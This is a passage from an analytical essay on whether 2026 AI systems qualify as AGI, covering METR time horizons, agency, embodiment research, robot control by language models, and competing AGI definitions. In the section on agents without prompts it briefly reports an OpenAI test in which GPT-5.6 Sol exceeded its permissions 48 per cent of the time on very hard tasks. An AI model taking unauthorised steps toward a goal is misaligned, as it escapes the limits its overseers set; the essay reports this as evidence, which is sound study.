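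GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than it would have if it had every skill it needed and only lost track of the task at random, at a steady rate per minute of work. In that case, its chance of success would halve with every 137 minutes of task length, and its 80 per cent horizon would be 44 minutes. The measured horizon is only 25 minutes.

METR's results for single tasks count against the explanation more strongly. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that lost track of what it was doing at random would complete a 137-minute task on all six runs only once in 64 cases. GPT-5 seems instead to have lacked abilities that only some of the tasks needed. A general lack of persistence would have spread its failures more evenly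 across the tasks.

METR's scale is nearly useless for the models of late 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks that long. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

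METR's tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons he estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the leading models of September, he estimated 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. These ratios are rough, since Naam converted a general index of ability into hours, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even if the ratios are several times too large, real work is far harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length.

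### Missing agency or missing abilities

These results can't show that AI systems lack goals of their own, because every test gives the system a goal and a signal to start. They could show that the systems lack initiative in the sense of persisting and setting sensible subgoals, but checking this requires looking at how the systems fail.

In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Astra showed initiative in choosing the settings, running the experiment and drawing a conclusion, but it failed to detect its own mistake, which is a failure of metacognition. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. That looks like a weakness in learning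 from examples or in visual judgment.

An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco had much more freedom. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that it fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without thinking, and lost $62,000 in four months. Like EVR, it kept making bad decisions.

Memory accounts for another part of the gap. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra did far better when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning, although nobody had increased its drive. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, list memory and "goal-directed autonomy" separately. Under the latter, they criticise current systems for failing to sustain goals over time and for depending on outside instructions. The first failing may be a memory problem, because a system that forgets its goal can't keep pursuing it. Better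 memory would not fix the second, because a system could remember every instruction and still wait for the next one.

Some evidence suggests that AI models also have a gap between knowing and doing. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues had small language models play a game in which each button paid a different amount on average. A good player sometimes tries a button it knows little about, in case it pays more. The largest model reasoned correctly about the buttons 87 per cent of the time. Even in those cases, it pressed the button that had paid best so far 58 per cent of the time, and the one it had reasoned it should press only 21 per cent.

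The models resemble the frontal-lobe patients who could explain the plan but didn't follow it, though the cause is probably different. A language model learns to write explanations from a vast number of human examples, but it may have had very little practice acting on its own explanations. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the models further by rewarding good play. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

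So most of the failures with a known cause come from missing abilities, which weakens one common argument for separating ability from agency. If a system does badly at open-ended work because it can't judge its own results, its thinking ability is lower than you would infer from its mathematics score.

### Agents that start without a prompt

A better test is whether developers can change how much a system does on its own initiative without changing its abilities. Personal agents suggest that they can. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular early in 2026, has a feature called a heartbeat, which prompts the language model at regular intervals to check whether anything needs attention. If an important email has arrived, the agent can deal with it without being asked. The same model waits for instructions when the heartbeat is switched off.

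The user sees initiative, although the model is still responding to a prompt, which now comes from a timer. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires self-directed action will say that the timer's owner, not the agent, decided that email was worth checking. But people also rely on signals they did not choose, such as hunger or an alarm clock. The agent does show limited initiative when it decides which email matters, though its user supplies the standard. The heartbeat gives the model an occasion to act, much as a relative's request did for Laplane's patients.

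Developers can also reduce initiative as ability rises. OpenAI tested whether models given a very hard or impossible task would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, never did. This is one test by the company that makes both models, and it covers only unauthorised steps toward a goal that someone else set. Even so, the result suggests that greater ability does not always bring more self-directed action.

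Stopping to ask a question can itself take initiative. Huxiu also describes a demonstration in which a user asked for a job-search website for a person changing careers. The previous model worked silently for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. Astra was less autonomous if autonomy is measured by time without supervision, but it asked without being told to, and its question addressed a gap in the instructions that could have spoiled the whole job.

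In paid research work, too, people still make the choices that matter most for self-direction. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction". Some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This shows that a system can have a great deal of research ability without choosing its own research, though it doesn't show that the system would be unable to choose.

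### A highly capable system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build AI that has thinking ability without self-directed action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and assign each a probability. The other would answer questions by weighing all the plausible theories, and would report how uncertain each answer was. If a doctor asked for the probability that a new drug damages the liver, the system would estimate it without preferring a high or low answer or trying to influence what the doctor did next. Bengio and his colleagues also want to use it to check other AI systems, by estimating the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action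 if the chance is too high.

The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete systems of this kind. Part of his argument is economic, since a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slow. He also argued that a system that can choose what to do can choose which data to learn from, which calculations are worth doing, and when to look something up. Each choice can make it better at thinking, so agency can increase a system's intelligence as well as put it to use.

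A guessing game shows how much choosing your own questions can help. Two players try to find a number between 1 and 1,000. The first chooses her questions, asking whether the number is above 500, then above 250 or 750, and so on. Ten questions are enough, because halving a thousand possibilities ten times leaves one. The second player is only told whether the number is above or below each of ten randomly drawn numbers. After those ten answers, he still has about 170 possibilities left on average.

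The first player did not need goals of her own to do this. A program that always asks about the middle of the remaining range would do just as well, and the person who picked the number can decide the game's purpose. Gwern's argument therefore supports agency in the modest sense of choosing steps toward a given goal, but gives no reason to think that a system must also choose the goal.

A Scientist AI could get most of the benefit here without acting. A person could ask it which question would be most informative, put that question to the opponent, and report the answer. This takes little time for ten questions, but it would be unworkable for a program such as AlphaZero, which had to choose every move in millions of practice games. Bengio's proposal is therefore most plausible in sciences where experiments are already slow and expensive. A drug trial takes years, so a few minutes for a person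 to approve its design would hardly matter.

Gwern also counts choices about what to compute as actions, such as choosing which line of reasoning to follow first. By that definition, almost any efficient thinker is an agent, even a mathematician lying still with her eyes shut, and a Scientist AI would need some agency too. If agency means acting on an environment, these choices are just part of thinking. Bengio and his colleagues would still have reason to worry about them, because a system that learns to steer its own reasoning toward better answers might also learn to influence the people who supply its data. It is not yet known whether training can produce the first habit without the second. Studying the leading models of 2026 can't settle this, because their developers trained them to act as well as to answer questions.

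## Whether general ability can develop and work without a body

A body might matter for developing general ability or for using it afterwards. The clearest experiment, raising a child with no body, is impossible, so the evidence comes from animals and people who lack part of what a body normally provides, and from computer systems that started with none of it. Most of this evidence concerns the causal claim, that general ability can't develop without a body. The constitutive claim, that a body is part of general intelligence, is harder to test this way because every animal and person in these studies had a body.

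### One kitten walks, the other rides

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment on whether animals have to move to learn to use their eyes. They raised kittens in the dark for the first weeks of life, then put them in pairs in a lit, round chamber with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness at the end of a beam and walked around. The other rode in a basket at the opposite end, and the beam carried it along the same path. Both kittens saw the stripes go past in much the same way, but only the walking kitten controlled that motion by moving itself.

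The main version used eight pairs of kittens. Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a board across a sheet of glass, with a patterned surface just beneath the glass on one side and a deep drop on the other. The walking kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve of their trials. The carried kittens chose as though they couldn't see the difference. Kittens normally stretch out their paws when someone lowers them towards a table, but the carried kittens didn't.

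The result supports a causal claim about a narrow ability, using sight to guide movement. It doesn't show that the carried kittens were worse at anything like reasoning. The loss was also temporary, since they behaved normally after two days of running free in a lit room. The carried kittens had working bodies and could walk about in their dark cages between sessions, but they lacked the experience of seeing the world change as they walked.

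Even that may not have been the cause. In 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues reported that kittens that couldn't walk around but could watch toy cars racing on a track learned to avoid the deep side. The carried kittens in the original experiment may have stopped paying attention to the stripes because the stripes didn't affect them.

### Children who can hardly move

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. Children with type I, the most severe of the three main childhood types, become weak before six months of age and, without treatment, never sit unaided. Those with type II can sit but never walk, and those with type III can walk, at least for some years. If Piaget's theory is right, these children should do badly on intelligence tests.

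Von Gontard and colleagues (2002), in *Intelligence and cognitive function in children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy*, gave intelligence tests to 96 patients aged 6 to 18, 45 healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. On visual pattern puzzles, the patients had an average IQ of 109.6, the siblings 107.3 and the other children 104.1. By adolescence, the patients did better than healthy children on the parts of the tests that depend most on acquired knowledge. Von Gontard and colleagues suggested that children who can't run around may put more effort into learning.

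Experiments on how well toddlers keep track of hidden objects test the theory more directly. In 2003 James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer compared healthy toddlers with toddlers who had spinal muscular atrophy. An experimenter hid a toy in her hand, passed the hand beneath several cloths and left the toy under one of them. The toddlers with the disease were better at finding it. In a later experiment, healthy toddlers also did better when they wore small weights on their arms. Reaching took more effort, which may have given them time to think instead of grabbing at the wrong cloth.

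These studies are strong evidence against the idea that a child must walk or handle objects extensively to develop general intelligence. They don't show that a child could develop it with no body at all. Children with the disease can see, hear and feel, and they can move their eyes and usually their faces and fingers. Many had some months of ordinary movement before they became weak. They also live among people who respond to them. A girl who can't reach a ball can tell her brother to roll it faster, so she still learns from the results of her own choices.

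Children with type I come closer to having no movement, but their results are hard to interpret. In 2017 Graziela Polido and her colleagues compared twelve of them with twelve healthy children on a computer game in which they used their eyes to find matching pairs. The children with type I found fewer pairs and took longer. New drugs now keep many more of these children alive, and several studies have since reported delays in language and thinking among them.

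Lack of movement might explain the delays, but so might other effects of the disease. Many of these children depend on breathing machines, miss school and spend long periods in hospital. Their bodies also make too little of a protein that plays a part in the brain, and some may have had too little oxygen. A better comparison would be with children who move just as little for a reason that does not affect the brain.

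### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth have never seen colour, and seeing it seems essential for knowing about it. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked twenty adults blind from birth and twenty sighted adults to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed about size, height, shape and texture, but they agreed least about colour.

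Kim and colleagues concluded from this pattern that blind people infer much of what they know about how animals look. If they learn that an unfamiliar animal is a bird, they can work out that it probably has feathers, wings and two legs, but its colour is harder to infer. The pattern would be surprising if they memorised what sighted people told them, because colour is the easiest of these features to put into words. Anyone can say that flamingos are pink, but few people could describe a flamingo's outline well enough for someone to recognise it.

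In a 2021 follow-up, Kim, Bedny and two colleagues asked blind and sighted people how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought this more likely for two pieces of the same fruit than for two cars. They also made similar judgments about invented objects from an imaginary island, and gave similar explanations. So although the blind participants didn't know the colours of some things, they understood why some kinds of thing have a typical colour and others don't.

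This evidence supports the limited claim that missing a sense causes a person to lack some knowledge. It counts against the broader claim that people can't understand something they have never perceived. But blind people have other senses and can move, so they bring a good deal of bodily experience to what they hear about colour. In a reply to the 2019 study, Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan showed that part of the knowledge is available without any such experience. They used the words that appear near animals' names in large collections of text to calculate how similar the animals are, and the results partly matched the judgments of both groups.

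### Words for things a model has never touched

Xu and colleagues compared language models with people on a much wider range of words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They took existing human ratings of about 4,400 words and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate the same words. Some ratings measured how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. Others measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or how much they use their hands, legs or other body parts with it.

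The models matched people most closely on features unrelated to the senses, less on sensory features, and least on movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, trained on images as well as text, were closer to people on visual features than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, trained on text alone. The images are a plausible cause, because although the newer models were also more advanced in other ways, greater general ability would probably have brought a more even improvement across features.

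The study supports the claim that text alone leaves gaps where bodily experience would help. It doesn't show that only a body can fill them, because images partly filled them and the models didn't need bodies to learn from images. It is also unclear how much the ratings reflect ability. A person blind from birth would presumably give unusual ratings for how strongly people experience the moon by sight, and nobody would take that as a sign that they lack general intelligence.

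These models are also several generations old. A harder test is whether a model that learned about cups from text and pictures can pick one up.

### How a language model moves an arm

A vision-language-action model takes in images and an instruction and produces robot movements. Engineers usually build one by taking a model that has already learned from text and images and training it further on recordings of robots. Each recording contains the camera images, the instruction the robot received and the movements it made.

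*Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways for a model to produce a robot's movements. The first, used in Google's RT-2, is to treat movements like words. If a robot's hand can move up to 10 centimetres left or right at a time, engineers can divide that range into 256 steps of about 0.8 millimetres and give each step its own symbol. The model then predicts the next movement as it would predict the next word. The second, used in Physical Intelligence's π0, is to attach another network that produces smooth, continuous movements.

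The earlier training gives a robot general knowledge about objects, such as what people use them for and where they usually keep them. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robotics*, point out that this knowledge doesn't include what is in front of the robot now or what its own arm can reach. The robot may have learned that cups belong in cupboards, but it still has to look for the cupboard and check that the door is open.

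Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports experiments that left out one kind of training data at a time to separate these contributions. Leaving out web data lowered the success rate with familiar kinds of object only from 83 to 82 per cent. The web data mattered more with unfamiliar kinds of object, because it helped the robot recognise what it had been told to pick up. Leaving out recordings from other robots or other homes made the robot worse at following instructions even with familiar kinds of object. On this evidence, a robot can learn what an object is from words and pictures, but needs records of physical action to learn how to handle it well.

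### Language models as robot controllers

In 2026 some language models became able to control robots without additional training. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a pair of simulated robot arms. At each turn, Astra received images from three cameras and the position of the arms, and chose where each gripper should go next. Ordinary software then calculated the joint movements. In 2,100 attempts at 42 tasks, Astra succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time. The best of 40 models built for controlling robots succeeded 19.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, 0.9 per cent.

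Astra and the robot models succeeded at very different tasks:

| Task | Astra | Best robot model on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Sort objects by a description | 30% | 0.7% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Play a matching tile | 0% | 90% |

In the last task, Astra could pick out the correct tile but never completed the move. While building the tower, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one. Showing it an example of a task done properly did not improve its performance overall.

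The comparison somewhat favours Astra because it received a written description of each task and how the test would score it, and the robot models did not. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra no robot training, but OpenAI's original training may have included some robot material. The researchers also can't tell whether the clumsiness came from a lack of physical knowledge, from poor vision, or from having to control an arm by specifying one position at a time, which would make a person clumsy too.

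Real arms pose problems that simulations leave out. Zhang and colleagues stopped after 33 recorded trials on real hardware because Astra's commands had damaged the equipment. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine general models on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. They limited how far an arm could move at once, and gave each model 20 attempts per task and up to 40 actions per attempt. The best models scored 45 to 48 per cent on average, mostly for finishing part of a task.

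Nine models had to stack bowls that were too wide for their grippers, and all of them worked out that they would have to pinch one side. But the sides were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it held a bowl. The better models lifted the gripper to see whether the bowl came with it. The weaker ones often misread the gripper and kept trying to grasp a bowl they were already holding. Five models stacked the bowls in at least 70 per cent of attempts, and the other four in at most 25 per cent. Checking a doubtful reading by trying something is a general reasoning skill, and here it partly made up for the models' lack of physical practice.

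Other tasks showed the limits of this approach. In 180 attempts to stand bottles upright, the models stood up one bottle in six of the attempts and never stood up two. Still, Leet and colleagues found that the best scores had doubled about every 54 days between July and October. At that pace, a score of 48 per cent would reach 96 in less than two months, so the trend will slow or the test will soon be too easy. By late November, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models held the top two places in an index that combines several robot tests. On the five tests the company has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time had risen from 25 to 43 per cent in three months.

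These results are evidence against the strong causal claim that a system must learn through its own body before it can think sensibly about physical tasks. Models that had learned largely from text and images could make plans for a robot arm, notice mistakes and recover from them. But people with bodies wrote the text and took the pictures, so the results are still consistent with the weaker causal claim that the models would have had nothing to learn from if nobody had a body.

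Engineers can also divide the work between two systems. In *HomeBody*, a project from Stanford and Caltech by Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), Astra directed a humanoid robot around a kitchen it had never seen. Astra decided what to do, and ready-made skills handled walking, grasping and opening drawers. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a similar pairing with π0.5. Across 50 attempts, π0.5 supplied 85.6 per cent of the movements, and Astra produced or corrected the rest. If a general model can hand over most of its movements in this way, it does not need detailed motor control to decide what to do.

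### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A robot that performs well in one setting may fail in another. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review published by Epoch AI in February, found that some robots already delivered food in cities and picked items in warehouses, but few demonstrations showed a robot coping with new objects or surroundings. Folding laundry and tidying came closest to being ready for homes. No robot had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or salad, and robots typically took three to ten times as long as people.

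Test scores depend heavily on how closely the test resembles a home. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* cites Stanford's 2026 report on AI, in which the best method succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time on a standard test of simple simulated tasks. On a test based on 1,000 realistic household activities, the best team fully completed only 12.4 per cent.

Even small changes to a task can lower a robot model's success rate. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compares two models that both succeeded about 98 per cent of the time in one test when the objects started in their standard positions. When the objects started elsewhere, π0.5 succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time and X-VLA 22.1 per cent. Adding two ordinary words to the instructions also made both models perform worse. A person who can put a carton in a basket can usually still do it after the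 carton has been moved.

The most informative test in real homes came from the American company Figure in September 2026. It rented 30 homes near San Francisco and had humanoid robots running its Helix 2.5 model tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56 per cent. To succeed, a robot had to finish the whole chore, which for tidying meant putting away 13 to 15 toys, without a person stepping in for safety. The judges did not know which model they were watching.

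The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained them on these chores elsewhere (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A success rate of 56 per cent is also well below what a household would want. If each chore had that chance of success and the outcomes were independent, a robot would complete all three in a home only about 18 per cent of the time (0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56).

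Figure's comparison model also helps show where the skill came from. It had the same design and the same training on the chores, but no earlier training on a huge collection of recordings of human behaviour, and it succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. The Chinese news report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from 腾讯科技, says that Helix 2.5 learned from those recordings alone before its training on the chores. The previous version, Helix 02, started from a model already trained on language and images. So a robot can learn useful physical skills without first learning from text, just as a language model can develop a great deal of reasoning ability without a robot. Helix 2.5 has been shown to do only three chores, so it is not generally intelligent, but it learned them partly from the recorded experience of human bodies.

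Skills can transfer between robots as well. *π0.7* (2026) reports that a model controlled a robot as it folded laundry, although the model's training included no examples of that kind of robot folding laundry. The same model operated an espresso machine without further training. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which some people use as a test of general intelligence, is harder because the robot must also find everything it needs.

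Companies still plan to give robots a lot of human help. Salvador reports that buyers of 1X's home robot, NEO, will be able to book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a review of research on robot autonomy, found no evidence of a robot working unattended for long periods across a broad range of tasks.

A supporter of embodiment can fairly say that an ordinary adult would make a bed in an unfamiliar house almost every time, but a robot may do housework poorly for several reasons. It may misunderstand what a tidy room looks like, which is a gap in cognitive ability. Or it may know exactly what to do but have fingers that can't hold a sheet, which is a physical limitation like Stephen Hawking's.

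### Whether acting improves thinking elsewhere

If physical action were an important source of general ability, training a model to control a robot should make it better at other things, such as mathematics or understanding a story. There is little sign of this so far, and robot researchers worry more that the training will make models worse at other things. *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) warns that training a model to imitate robot movements can weaken its original understanding of language and images. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes the common precaution of mixing ordinary images and text into the robot training. They made up 3.4 per cent of that model's training material.

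Training on almost any narrow task can make a neural network worse at others, so this forgetting doesn't show that having a body is bad for thinking. A child who learns to ride a bicycle doesn't forget how to add, so the problem lies in how engineers train these models.

The best evidence for a benefit is modest. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) reports on a model that received extra training in reasoning about physical scenes and tasks. Its overall performance on seven general tests of image understanding fell very slightly, but it improved on two of them, MMMU (university-level questions) and ScienceQA (school science questions). Practice at moving can't explain the improvement, because the engineers added the part that controls a robot afterwards. Extra training with images and questions might have helped whatever its subject.

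Language models also became good at mathematics before they could control an arm. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, yet the later GPT-5.5 almost never succeeded with the simulated arms. Mathematical reasoning therefore does not require skill at controlling a body, at least in a system that can learn from what people have written.

It is not yet known whether such skill would help, but researchers could find out with a version of the kitten experiment. They would train two identical models on the same text. One would also control a robot, and the other would receive a recording of the robot's sensor data without controlling its movements. If the first model then did better at mathematics or at following an argument, acting would have helped in a way that watching alone did not. If it did better only at handling objects, the benefit of a body would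 be as narrow as the one Held and Hein found.

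## How each definition judges the AI systems of 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, some people said it was AGI and others denied it, though both groups were mostly looking at the same test results. Applying each definition to the same systems shows how much of their disagreement was about what "AGI" means and how much was about what Astra could do.

### The announcements of September 2026

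Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Speaking for himself, he said "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*), but he left readers to decide for themselves.

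Before the launch, he had made a different claim in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He expected that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That prediction depends on people's opinions as well as the technology, so it could come true without a better model if enough people lowered their thresholds.

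OpenAI has a vaguer definition besides the one in its charter, covering any AI "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans this meant and what the AI had to be smarter at. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and also suggested that it was "sort of" here.

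Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, without defining AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false.

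Huang had already declared AGI in March, by a definition that the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him. Fridman asked when an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, with a qualification quoted in Fortune (2026): "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." An AI would then pass even if investors only briefly overvalued its company, so the test would partly measure investors' judgment.

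OpenAI's most striking score came on ARC Prize's games, but the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already warned in March, when it launched the games and every leading model scored below 1 per cent, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Marcus replied to Brockman on the day of the launch, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He was impressed. While playing the games, Astra had invented a compact, algebra-like notation for recording where objects were and which moves to make next. Marcus felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, so he could disagree with Brockman without disputing how Astra had played the games.

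The research firm Forrester took a middle position in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It expects AGI to arrive in stages. In the first stage, a system only has to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision and carry out related tasks over several days. This definition includes some agency, but it does not require the generality that the term AGI refers to.

Huxiu argued that the disagreement showed that AGI had not arrived, because a system that had crossed the threshold would end the argument. This follows only if everyone has the same threshold in mind. People would still disagree about an imaginary system that only answers questions, however well, because some require self-directed action and others don't.

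### Which tests Astra had passed

On 10 September the AGI Society, which publishes research on general intelligence, compared Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed since 1950. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Astra's clearest success was in the ARC games, where it came within a tenth of a percentage point of a perfect score on the harness adapted for OpenAI's models. The Society listed only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to originate something that its designers can't explain from its design. Passing may be weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can't explain much of what even a modest neural network produces.

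Astra had plenty of room for improvement on other tests. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work; and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nobody has agreed what score an AGI would need on any of these tests, so it would be misleading to say that Astra failed them.

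The Society also acknowledged that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Several tests on its list are hard to run on a language model. In the coffee test, which Scientific American says is often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The Robot Student Test would send a machine to university, and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test concerns whether machines can do the jobs people do for a living. OpenAI sells Astra as software, so an examiner would have to connect it to a robot to run the coffee test. If the robot dropped the pot, it might be unclear whether Astra or the robot's hand had failed.

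### The ten tasks

The Society's list also includes ten tasks from a bet. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that AI would show strong evidence of generality if it could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, thinks it will. If he is wrong he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus is wrong Marcus gives $2,000. They describe four of the tasks as ones you might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. In that order, the tasks appear to be:

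- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, including when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write an engaging and accurate short biography or obituary; learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts: write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
- The most proficient people: write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

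A system that can't produce the book, the screenplay or the discovery can do at most seven tasks, so reaching eight requires at least one achievement that hardly any human will ever match. An ordinary adult would manage only about four. A definition of general intelligence has to include ordinary adults, so this list can't serve as one, and Marcus and Brundage don't offer it as one. Eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but six would be little evidence against it.

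Roytburg overlooks this when she uses the tasks to make the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues concrete. Marcus and Brundage wrote the list ten months before that definition appeared, and very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told her that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He is probably right, but most people would not meet the standard either.

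Astra's best case is the video game task, but the ARC games are small and simple, while the bet covers almost any game. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. So a system with no body could win the bet for Brundage.

### The verdicts side by side

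The table judges the leading systems by each definition. The verdicts marked "not shown" could change with a single experiment.

| Definition | What it requires | Best evidence by December 2026 | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Language models did tasks in 2023 that nobody had directly trained them to do | Yes, since 2023 |
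| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Fluent conversation, olympiad medals, doctoral-level problems | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten cognitive domains | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025, with zero for storing new memories | No for GPT-5 |
| Burnell and colleagues' profile | A comparison with adults on ten faculties, with no threshold for AGI | Very strong mathematics, but weak checking of its own work | No yes-or-no answer |
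| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments, with no threshold | Nobody can calculate an exact score | No yes-or-no answer |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | A listed score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, on small games | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours | No |
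| Fridman's test | Starting a company and building it up to $1 billion | An AI running a small shop lost $62,000 in four months | Not shown |
| Self-chosen goals | Starting activity and choosing at least some of its own goals | Personal agents start on a timer and follow their users' wishes | No |
| The coffee test | Making coffee in a stranger's home | Robots finished 56% of three other chores in unfamiliar homes | Not shown |

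The AI systems of 2026 clearly qualify as generally intelligent under only two of these definitions, both of which concern cognitive ability alone. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also concerns ability alone, but GPT-5 fell far short of it. Leaving agency and embodiment out of the definition doesn't settle whether these systems qualify, because people who define general intelligence by ability disagree about how much is enough.

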